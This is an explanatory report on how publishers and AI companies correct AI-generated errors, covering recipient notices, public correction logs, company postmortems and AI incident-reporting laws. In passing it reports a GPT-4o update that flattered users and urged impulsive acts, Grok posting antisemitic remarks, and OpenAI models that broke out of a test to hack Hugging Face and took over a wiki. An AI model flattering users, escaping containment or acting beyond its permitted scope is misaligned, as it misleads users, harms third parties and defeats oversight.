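A publisher may worry that telling subscribers about errors will make them trust it less, and Freitag and colleagues found that it does, slightly. They showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man from Toronto had become an executioner for ISIS. They adapted the tweet from a real story that the CBC had retracted. Participants then saw a second feed, which contained a retraction by the CBC, someone else's tweet questioning the story, both or neither.

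| Second feed | Still thought the claim accurate | Change in trust in the CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3% | – |
| Someone else questioned the story | 53.2% | −0.06 |
| The CBC retracted the story | 19.0% | −0.11 |

The retraction changed people's beliefs a great deal but their trust only a little. It worked much better than an outside critic's tweet. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only questioned the source. Adding the critic's tweet made the retraction less effective, perhaps because it confused people.

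Paying subscribers might react more strongly than these participants did. The researchers chose the CBC partly because it is not well known in the United States, and trust fell further among people who already trusted the media more. The experiment tested only one retraction, so it can't show what happens to trust when somebody receives one every month.

A newspaper that keeps quiet about an error may also lose trust, because somebody else may expose it. A publisher of personalised briefings runs much less of this risk because outsiders never see them, and it can usually avoid even a small loss of trust by saying nothing. It would therefore be unwise to let whoever is responsible for keeping subscribers decide whether to tell users. A written rule, agreed before anything goes wrong, would make it harder to stay silent.

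### Earlier attempts to reach people individually

In 2020 the News Co/Lab at Arizona State University, which also supported the CBC experiment, began testing Correx, a tool meant to send a correction along the same paths on social media as the original story. News Co/Lab's *Introducing the Correx tool* describes how an editor at the Kansas City Star used it to find out who on Twitter had shared an article about coronavirus cases. The editor posted an update and replied to some of the sharers who had large followings, hoping they would pass it on. One of them thanked the newspaper for its "outstanding journalism". The Uruguayan newspaper El País used Correx to correct a story about customs rules for online purchases, and its social media editor said some people who usually disliked the paper had praised it in response.

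These results are encouraging but anecdotal. News Co/Lab gives no figures for how many readers of the original stories saw the corrections, and the Star's example was an update rather than a correction. The tool could find people who had shared a story publicly, but not those who had only read it.

In April 2020, Facebook said it would show a message to people who had liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to harmful false posts about COVID-19 that it had since removed. The message linked to a World Health Organization page about common myths. Critics objected that it didn't tell people which post they had reacted to or what was wrong with it. Someone who had liked a post about drinking bleach could easily have taken the message for a general public health announcement.

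The messages also missed everyone who had seen a false post without reacting to it. The campaign group Avaaz, which had pressed Facebook to send corrections, examined about 100 pieces of coronavirus misinformation that month. It estimated that people had shared them 1.7 million times and viewed them 117 million times. Some viewers will have liked or commented without sharing, but probably most did not react at all.

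Facebook found that people hadn't understood why they were getting the messages, and in December 2020 it replaced them with more specific notifications. These showed the removed post, how the user had interacted with it and why Facebook had taken it down. People who had only viewed the post still received no notification.

Twitter made the same distinction in January 2018, when it began emailing American users who had followed, retweeted or liked accounts linked to a Russian propaganda operation. It first planned to notify about 678,000 people and soon raised the number to 1.4 million. Twitter had already suspended the accounts, so recipients couldn't look back at what they had liked.

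A briefing service that records its outputs could avoid both weaknesses by writing to everyone who received the error, whether or not they reacted to it, and showing them the exact passage.

AI companies have traced affected users for other reasons. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some subscribers' payment details to other users. OpenAI calculated that it might have affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, and contacted them. Such a leak is easier to trace than a false answer because engineers can identify the accounts from the time and type of fault, without searching conversations.

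### Legal duties to tell earlier recipients

When an organisation corrects or erases somebody's personal data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the regulation, a recipient can be an individual, so the duty could plausibly cover chatbot users. If Arve Hjalmar Holmen won his case, for example, OpenAI might have to notify any other users who were shown ChatGPT's false claim that he murdered his children.

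The exemption gives companies an incentive to delete their records. A company that had deleted everything could truthfully say that tracing the recipients was impossible, which a company with searchable records would find hard to argue. News publishers may be able to avoid the duty altogether, because EU countries can exempt journalism from much of the GDPR.

Article 19 also entitles the person to ask who the recipients were. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people can generally demand the recipients' actual identities. That makes sense when a company has sold somebody's address to advertisers, but if it applied to chatbots, Holmen could find out which of his neighbours had asked ChatGPT about him.

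American law on credit reports is narrower but more practical. When a credit bureau deletes an inaccurate item from someone's file, that person can ask it to notify anyone who received the report for employment purposes in the past two years, or for any other purpose in the past six months. The person has to name these recipients, but the bureau must disclose who has obtained the report. There are usually only a few to notify, most of them businesses that used the report to make a decision.

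Both duties, like defamation law, protect the person the false information describes, so they would not help a woman who had compared her liver results with a range for men.

### Too many notices, and too much tracing

If 3% of briefings were wrong and the publisher found every error, each subscriber would get about 11 notices a year. That seems tolerable, especially if most are a few lines at the top of the next briefing. But if the publisher wrote to everyone whose briefing used the same article, and only one in eight of them had been shown the error, as with the invented quotation, each subscriber would get about 88 notices a year, 77 of them needless. People would soon stop reading them. The publisher can send fewer notices by leaving out trivial errors and combining the less urgent ones, but it shouldn't leave a dangerous error for a weekly list.

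A subscriber who got 11 notices a year might well conclude that the briefing was unreliable. She would be right, and the remedy is to make fewer errors.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the publisher has to link people to what they read to tell them it was wrong. Storing briefings separately from names limits how much staff learn, but the notice itself can also expose private information. A lock-screen message reading "Correction to your briefing about HIV treatment" may reveal to a subscriber's family something the subscriber had kept from them. For sensitive subjects, the notice should mention only the date, and the reader should have to sign in to see the rest.

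Some people would rather not have a traceable record, even if it means missing corrections. The publisher could let them keep their briefings only on their own phones. When it discovered an error, it would send the same description of the false claim to every phone, and the app would search the stored briefings and display a notice if it found a match. Apps that warned people about contact with a COVID-19 case worked similarly, by comparing codes on the phone. The publisher would never learn who had received the false quotation, but it couldn't check whether the search had worked, count how many people it had reached, or notify anyone who had deleted the app.

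## Publishing a correction when there is no page to correct

Even a publisher with complete records can't write to everyone who believes that the finance minister has announced a fuel tax rise. Its search missed 150 of the subscribers whose briefings contained the invented quotation, so they won't get a message. Other people never received the briefing but heard the claim from someone who had. A public notice can reach both groups. Someone who hears at work that fuel tax is going up will probably search for the minister's name rather than the briefing service, so the notice should be on an open web page that search engines can find.

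Public notices also help people who check the publisher's work. If a publisher tells only the affected subscribers, outsiders can't see how often it makes corrections. With a public list, a journalist might notice that three invented quotations in a month all followed changes to the prompt. Outsiders can also criticise the repair, as they did when Anthropic published code related to a fault in 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a commenter, Mike Hearn, pointed out that Anthropic's test for the fault only printed its results, and that the company seemed to lack automated tests for that part of its software.

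### What AI companies have published

AI companies rarely publish anything they call a correction. The nearest equivalent is a postmortem, a published account of what failed, why, and how the company fixed it.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three separate faults that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and syntax errors into code. The third sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token when choosing the next one.

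About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the first fault had at least one message go to the wrong server. This share far exceeds 0.8% partly because people send many messages. Even if the rate of misrouted messages had stayed at 0.8% and the errors had been random, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than others. Anthropic had earlier said on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), only that the fault affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may have been true on average, but it would have given users little idea of how likely they were to encounter the fault.

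Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Privacy controls also limited their access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic can explain an ordinary outage much faster. In January 2026 it published the times, the cause and an apology 32 minutes after one ended (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2026). Engineers can count failed requests automatically, but the server processes a bad answer the same way as any other.

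*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, traces further problems with Claude Code that spring to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default level of reasoning to make it faster, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. The company had undone all three changes by 20 April.

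Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which cap how much they can use Claude. This was sensible compensation because the bug had probably used up people's allowances faster, and Anthropic didn't need to find out who was affected. But subscribers who had used little of their allowance gained almost nothing, and the reset couldn't fix any bad code that people had already added to their software.

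Many users remained angry about how long the explanation had taken. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said its postmortem fully documented the causes.

OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT a year earlier because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, noticed the problem by 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. In a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.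 Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it.

In the second notice, OpenAI is unusually frank about a bad decision. It also admitted that it should have announced the update and that it had said too little in its release notes. But it gave no example of a harmful answer and no advice for people who had acted on one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many of them had used the faulty version.

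A few months later, Elon Musk's company xAI apologised after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on 7 July 2025 had brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*), and said it was publishing the new prompt.

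### How postmortems compare with newspaper corrections

A newspaper correction states what was wrong and what is right, and usually gives the date of the article, and often the page, so that readers can tell whether they might have seen the mistake. Anyone who read the article was affected, so the correction doesn't need to say who was, but a notice about personalised output needs to include this so that users can tell whether it concerns them.

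| Notice | What was wrong | What is right | Whom it affected | When | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Three faults in running the models | No corrected answers | Shares of requests and users for the first fault, and models for all three | Dates for each fault | Status page and engineering blog |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A lower reasoning setting, a bug and a bad instruction | No corrected answers | Products and models, without a number of users | Dates for each fault | Engineering blog |
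| OpenAI, 2025 | An update that agreed too readily | No corrected answers | ChatGPT users, without a number | Dates of release and withdrawal | Company website |
| xAI, 2025 | Old instructions in Grok's prompt | An explanation of the fault | Users of Grok on X | 16 hours from the evening of 7 July | A thread on X |

The companies are fairly good at giving dates and causes, but their postmortems describe system faults and seldom mention any false statement that a user received, with good reason. A newspaper starts with a false sentence to correct, whereas these companies started with a fault that could have spoiled answers on any subject, so Anthropic couldn't have corrected them all in one sentence.

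Anthropic could still have told people what not to rely on, much as a publisher can retract an article without knowing which parts are true. For example, it could have advised anyone who had used Sonnet 4 for programming between 29 August and 4 September to check the code again. It might even have been able to write to them, because it must have had some way of matching misrouted messages to users, at least temporarily, to calculate that 30% of Claude Code users had a message go to the wrong server. The postmortem doesn't mention any individual notices.

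The companies could also make their notices more prominent. In March 2026 Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in a dialog box inside Claude Code, but its engineering blog, which many users probably never read, carried the detailed account of why the change was a mistake. The dialog box would have been a good place to link to that account. xAI's apology was better placed, since it appeared on the same social network as Grok's posts.

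OpenAI moved towards regular disclosure in September 2026 with a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. With the framework, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The framework probably would not cover an ordinary factual mistake.

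Outsiders keep public records of false answers. A November 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database records allegations that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI misstated British tax rules and advised people to exceed the limits on ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account. The entry lists the systems and the groups of people allegedly harmed, but is based on a single report. The database's editors have no access to the companies' records, so they can't count how many users received the same advice.

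### A public notice for the false quotation

The briefing service is in a better position than Anthropic was, because it knows both the false claim and the truth. Suppose the engineers reversed the faulty change to the prompt at 11 a.m. on the day of the error. By the next morning, staff have read the flagged briefings and checked a sample of the others. The publisher could then post this notice:

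> **The finance minister has not decided whether to raise fuel tax**
>
> *Correction published on Wednesday 4 March at 8 a.m.*
>
> The minister told reporters on Monday that she had not ruled out raising fuel tax. She has not announced a rise. Some personal briefings that we sent between 6 a.m. and 11 a.m. on Tuesday 3 March quoted her as announcing one. The software that writes the briefings made up the quotation, and its wording varied between briefings. We have found the false quotation in 1,350 briefings and have written to the subscribers who received them. We estimate that another 70 to 300 briefings contained it. Subscribers can sign in to check theirs. If somebody passed the claim on to you, please send them this notice. A change to the software's instructions caused the error. We have reversed the change and are testing whether the error is gone. Our original article was correct.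 We apologise to the minister and to everyone we misinformed.

The headline needs to be true by itself because many people will read only that. The notice has to mention the false claim so that people who heard it second-hand can recognise it, but it doesn't reproduce any version of the quotation. It also doesn't promise that the problem is solved, since the engineers haven't finished testing.

The publisher should show the notice in its app and link to it from the original article, with a sentence saying that the article itself was accurate, because somebody who has heard about the tax rise may well look for the story there.

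### A searchable corrections log

A notice will soon drop out of sight, so the publisher also needs a permanent log. Each entry should cover one false claim, however many briefings contained it.

| Field | Entry for the false quotation |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 2026-031 |
| What is right | The minister has not ruled out raising fuel tax, and has not announced a rise |
| What was wrong | An invented quotation in which she announced one, in several wordings |
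| Evidence | Link to the version of the article that the software read |
| Subject and people named | Fuel tax; the finance minister |
| Time and version | 3 March, 6–11 a.m.; prompt version 58 |
| Number of briefings | 1,350 found, and an estimated 70 to 300 more |
| How the publisher learned of it | A subscriber's complaint |
| Cause | A change to the prompt |
| Repair and test | Change reversed; no false quotations in 15,000 test briefings |
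| Who has received a notice | 1,350 subscribers and the minister |
| History | Published 4 March; test result added 9 March |

Readers should be able to search the log by subject, person and date. Researchers would also want to search by cause and software version, and to download the whole log, as they can with the database of retracted academic papers. If the publisher changes an entry, it should keep the old version visible so that it can't quietly lower its estimate of how many people it misinformed.

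Each entry should put the true statement first, partly because search engines and chatbots may read the log too. If the false claim had its own paragraph, they might extract it without the correction.

Some entries could hurt the people they are meant to help. If a briefing falsely accused a private person of murder, a permanent, searchable entry naming him would keep him linked to the accusation. The publisher should leave his name out unless he asks to be named. It should also leave out details that could identify a subscriber, which is a particular risk when only one person received the error.

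### Which errors are worth publishing

At an error rate of 3%, a publisher would need 1,000 hours to write a separate notice for each of the day's 6,000 faulty briefings, at ten minutes per notice. Grouping the errors by claim would shorten the list considerably, but readers could still struggle to find a false statement about the dose of a medicine among corrections to misspelt street names. Every notice also risks introducing a false claim to people who had never heard it.

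Publishing everything would also make careful publishers look bad. A service that checks 1,500 briefings a day will find more errors than one that checks none. A rival could easily use the length of that service's log against it, which might lead the publisher to check less.

Some faults need only a brief explanation. When Grok sent users gibberish in August 2026, xAI acknowledged a temporary bug, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). A longer correction would have achieved little, because gibberish doesn't leave anyone with a false belief.

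For errors that people might believe, the publisher could base its decision on how many recipients its individual notices have missed:

$$U = N(1-r)$$

Here *N* is the number of people who received the error, *r* is the share of them the publisher has reached, and *U* is the number still uninformed. For the invented quotation, *U* is 1,500 × (1 − 0.9), or 150.

If an error could harm someone's health, finances, legal rights or chance to vote, the publisher should issue a prominent public notice unless it is confident that *U*, the number of affected recipients its correction hasn't reached, is zero. For a false account of public affairs, or of what somebody said or did, it could issue the notice when *U* might be ten or more. If its corrections normally reach 90% of recipients, *U* would be ten for an error in about 100 briefings, or one in 2,000 of that day's briefings. The threshold of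 ten is a judgement, and another publisher might reasonably choose 50.

Below that threshold, any error serious enough for an individual notice should still get an entry in the log. The publisher can leave trivial errors out of the log, but it should count them in a monthly estimate of how common errors are, published with the number of briefings it checked. Readers could then tell whether a short log meant few errors or little checking.

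The publisher should use the upper end of its estimate of *U*, so that a poor search doesn't excuse it from publishing. If it had kept no records, *r* would be zero and ten faulty briefings would be enough to require a notice, though the publisher would have to estimate their number from complaints or tests.

A threshold of ten would be far too low for ordinary mistakes by ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in April 2026, according to Nolan. An error that reached one in a million of them would reach 900 people, and there are probably very many such errors. OpenAI could set a higher threshold for ordinary mistakes and begin with the dangerous errors it has already confirmed through complaints or its own tests.

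Whatever threshold a company chooses, it should publish the rule in advance. An outside auditor could then take a random sample of the confirmed errors that the company didn't publish and check whether it followed its own rule.

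## Reporting to authorities, and what the rules leave out

After finding the invented quotation, the briefing service's publisher could write to 1,350 subscribers, post a public notice and update its log without telling any authority. Current AI laws don't require it to do more. Several require companies to file incident reports (notices of a failure or harm), but lawmakers wrote these duties with deaths, cyberattacks and uncontrollable models in mind.

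Even a serious cyberattack can fall outside the reporting rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the attack didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A false sentence about fuel tax is much less likely to meet that threshold.

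### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both depend on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, it means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
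- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that much of this is vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how different people are supposed to agree on when an incident is serious.

The provider of a high-risk system has to report incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the time limits, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The general limit is 15 days, but it drops to 10 if somebody dies, and to two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective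 action.

During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is sensible for software whose mistakes are hard to reproduce, but it could delay a repair. Keeping a working copy of the faulty version would reduce that problem. The article does not require the provider to tell users.

It is unclear whether this duty has started. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as in force for AI in certain regulated products. However, the law also postponed the provisions that determine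 which systems are high-risk, and it is difficult to see how an authority could enforce the duty before those provisions apply.

The amendment also changed who receives some of the reports. If a high-risk system is part of a very large search engine, or if one company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report normally goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the change). The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so although Google's search summaries and ChatGPT would both come under the AI Office, the duty doesn't apply to search summaries, which aren't high-risk.

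The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. It published a draft that autumn and took comments until 7 November. According to its web page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the Commission wants its approach to fit with the international work described below. The draft counts misclassifications, downtime and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. These categories could include wrong answers, but a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed results.

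The other duty, in Article 55(1)(c), has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

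The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies that sign the code are supposed to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks. They don't have to report each one. To encourage candour, the code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same position, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

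In 2026 OpenAI reported some incidents to the Commission but not others. It notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the takeover met the definition of a serious incident. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems.

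Lawyers don't agree on whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported either. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding. If specialists can't agree about a successful hack of another company, a provider could easily persuade itself that it doesn't have to report a wrong answer.

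### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury (CalMatters (2025)).

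The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

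A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular type. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes the model commits without supervision, and a model evading control.

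New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They use essentially the same definitions and give companies 72 hours to report. In New York, companies will report to the Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*), which may accept compliance with a federal rule instead. In Illinois, they will report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

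The reports can be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. They don't ask for the number of people affected. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reproduces New York's list.

Members of the public can also file reports, so in principle someone injured by a model could tell the state what the developer had left out. But in California she could not read the developer's report, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)).

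The United States has no federal law that clearly requires such reports. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on advanced AI, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. That bill has not become law, and it would not cover ordinary factual errors.

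### The rules side by side

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. No company has to use it, but anyone who adopts it must complete seven of its 29 fields. The OECD defines an incident more broadly than the American states do, to include a "series of events" that leads to harm. It also has a category for hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

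| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable models | California | New York and Illinois | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but start date unclear | Law since August 2025, plus a voluntary code | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| What triggers a report | A failure that leads to a listed harm | The same | A catastrophe, injury after theft or loss of control, or dangerous deception | Essentially the same as California | Harm, or a plausible risk of it |
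| How severe the harm must be | One death or serious injury is enough, as is a breach of certain rights | The same | One injury for theft or loss of control; over 50 people or $1 billion for a catastrophe | Essentially the same as California | No minimum |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; in Illinois, 24 if danger is imminent | None |
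| Who receives it | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Financial regulator (New York); emergency agency and attorney general (Illinois) | Whoever adopts the form |
| Does it become public? | Not routinely | Not routinely | No, apart from a yearly summary | Yearly reports by the state | Up to whoever adopts it |
| Must affected users be told? | No | No | No | No | No |
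| Is a correction required? | The provider must correct the system, but need not publish anything | The report must cover possible corrective measures | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter most to a reader who received a false answer. An editor who breaches IPSO's code has to publish a correction where readers will see it, but a company could comply with every regime in this table and still leave its users believing something false.

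The yearly reports won't fill the gap quickly. New York's new office will issue one (*What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025)), but Illinois's first isn't due until January 2029, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

### A false quotation in 1,500 briefings

The publisher of the briefing service has no duty under any of these laws, because it didn't develop a frontier model and a news briefing isn't on the EU's high-risk list. If the publisher rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, only that company might have to report anything.

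In America the supplier wouldn't have to report this, because nobody was injured and an invented quotation is not one of the listed catastrophes. Even if a subscriber had been physically harmed, the supplier wouldn't have lost control of its model in the sense the laws intend, because the model was still performing its task, though badly.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and unlike the other items on the list, the infringement doesn't have to be "serious" in itself. The GDPR obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. On a literal reading, a model that invents a statement by a named minister might therefore cause a reportable incident.

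No regulator appears to have applied the definition this way, and there are good reasons to doubt that one would. If every false statement about a real person counted, a large chatbot might generate thousands of serious incidents a day. News publishers are also exempt from much of the GDPR in many countries. This reading is more plausible for an accusation like the one ChatGPT made against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which did him grave harm and didn't involve a newspaper.

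Even if the supplier has a duty to report, it can report only what it knows about, and it would have no copy of the briefings under the zero-retention agreement that made sense for privacy. The publisher would have that evidence but no duty to report it.

### Wrong liver-test ranges in search summaries

Google's summaries with ranges for adult men are a more serious case, since a woman who wrongly concluded that she was well might have skipped treatment. In the EU, one person's serious illness would be enough to require a report, even if the summary caused it only indirectly. Google would plausibly have had to report it if the summaries counted as a high-risk system, but they don't. The duty for general-purpose models might apply instead, because Google also makes the model behind the summaries.

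Someone would have to connect the illness with the summary, though. A doctor treating advanced liver disease is unlikely to ask what the patient read on her phone eight months earlier, and the patient may not remember. Article 73 requires the provider to report after it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident. If nobody makes the connection, the time limit never starts.

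The American laws wouldn't cover the liver ranges, however many people died, because bad medical information isn't among the types of catastrophe they list. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source, and the figures in Google's summary came from web pages. That exclusion makes less sense here than for a weapons recipe that anyone can find in a library, because Google took ranges that were accurate for some people and presented them to everyone without context.

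### A fault that degrades a share of all answers

Under the Commission's draft guidance, a significant drop in accuracy could count as a malfunction. The faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks in 2025 fit the idea of a malfunction very well.

But Anthropic's postmortem doesn't describe any death, injury or serious damage, so there was no serious incident under the EU's definition, and nothing close to a critical one under California's SB 53, which wasn't yet in force anyway. Some of the faulty code quite possibly caused damage later, but Anthropic couldn't easily have known, since the code would have been running on somebody else's computer.

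This division of knowledge is a general problem when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a firm uses Claude in a tool that screens job applications, which is a high-risk use in the EU. The firm might notice that it had rejected good candidates but not know why, while Anthropic might know about the fault but not about the candidates. The amended AI Act partly addresses this. When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to tell them about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. That provision is postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't apply to a news briefing.

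### Why rules about single events miss small errors

Rules like California's ask how much harm one incident did. Let $h_i$ be the harm from output *i*. A report is due only if

$$\max_i h_i \geq T$$

where *T* is the threshold, but what matters to the public is the total, $\sum_i h_i$. With a newspaper or a broadcast, one item can reach a million people, so a single $h_i$ can be very large. When each output has only one reader, a wrong answer will rarely injure more than one person. If *T* is 50 people, a company could injure thousands of them, one at a time, without reaching it.

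Suppose a million people see a misleading summary of liver tests. One in 10,000 of them skips an appointment because of it, and one in ten of those becomes seriously ill as a result. Those ten people would be in different hospitals, probably months apart. A coach crash that hurt ten people would be on the news the same evening, but these ten cases might never be linked to each other or to the summary.

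An authority could avoid this problem by treating the shared cause as the incident and adding up the harm from every output it affected. The words "single incident" might allow that reading, since all ten illnesses came from one faulty summary. The OECD's "series of events" allows it more clearly. But adding up the harm would help only if somebody had counted the outputs, and none of the laws requires a company to count them.

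It also wouldn't help with the false quotation. The 1,500 people who got a wrong idea about fuel tax suffered no injury, so adding up the harm to each of them wouldn't reach any threshold. The same error before an election could matter a great deal, but it would harm the public's understanding, which these laws don't measure.

### The case for high thresholds

California lawmakers had reasons to keep SB 53 narrow. The California State Assembly describes it as a light-touch bill, narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed. It was meant to make the largest developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to be alerted to critical incidents with frontier models. An official watching for the first signs of a biological attack should not have to search for them among complaints about misquoted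 politicians.

A duty to report every wrong output would be unworkable. The briefing service alone would have to file about 2.2 million reports a year. If an official spent ten minutes on each, they would take 365,000 hours, enough work for more than 200 full-time staff. Banks have a milder form of this problem. They can face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom face consequences for reporting an innocent one, so British firms send the authorities more than 800,000 reports a year, many of them of little use.

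The authorities are not ready to handle many reports. According to Forkast, in June 2026 only nine of the 27 EU countries had fully designated the bodies that are supposed to supervise the AI Act.

Making news publishers report errors to the government raises another problem besides workload. A law that made them report false statements about the finance minister to a government department would give that government a list of the stories that embarrassed it, and a reason to ask for more. Press councils exist partly to keep judgements about news errors away from the state. If a news publisher has to report its errors to anyone, a press council would be a much better recipient.

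These are convincing arguments against sending individual errors to an emergency agency, but they don't show that companies should be allowed to keep their error rates private. A narrow rule can also fail at its own purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. GovAI likewise notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents had hacked.

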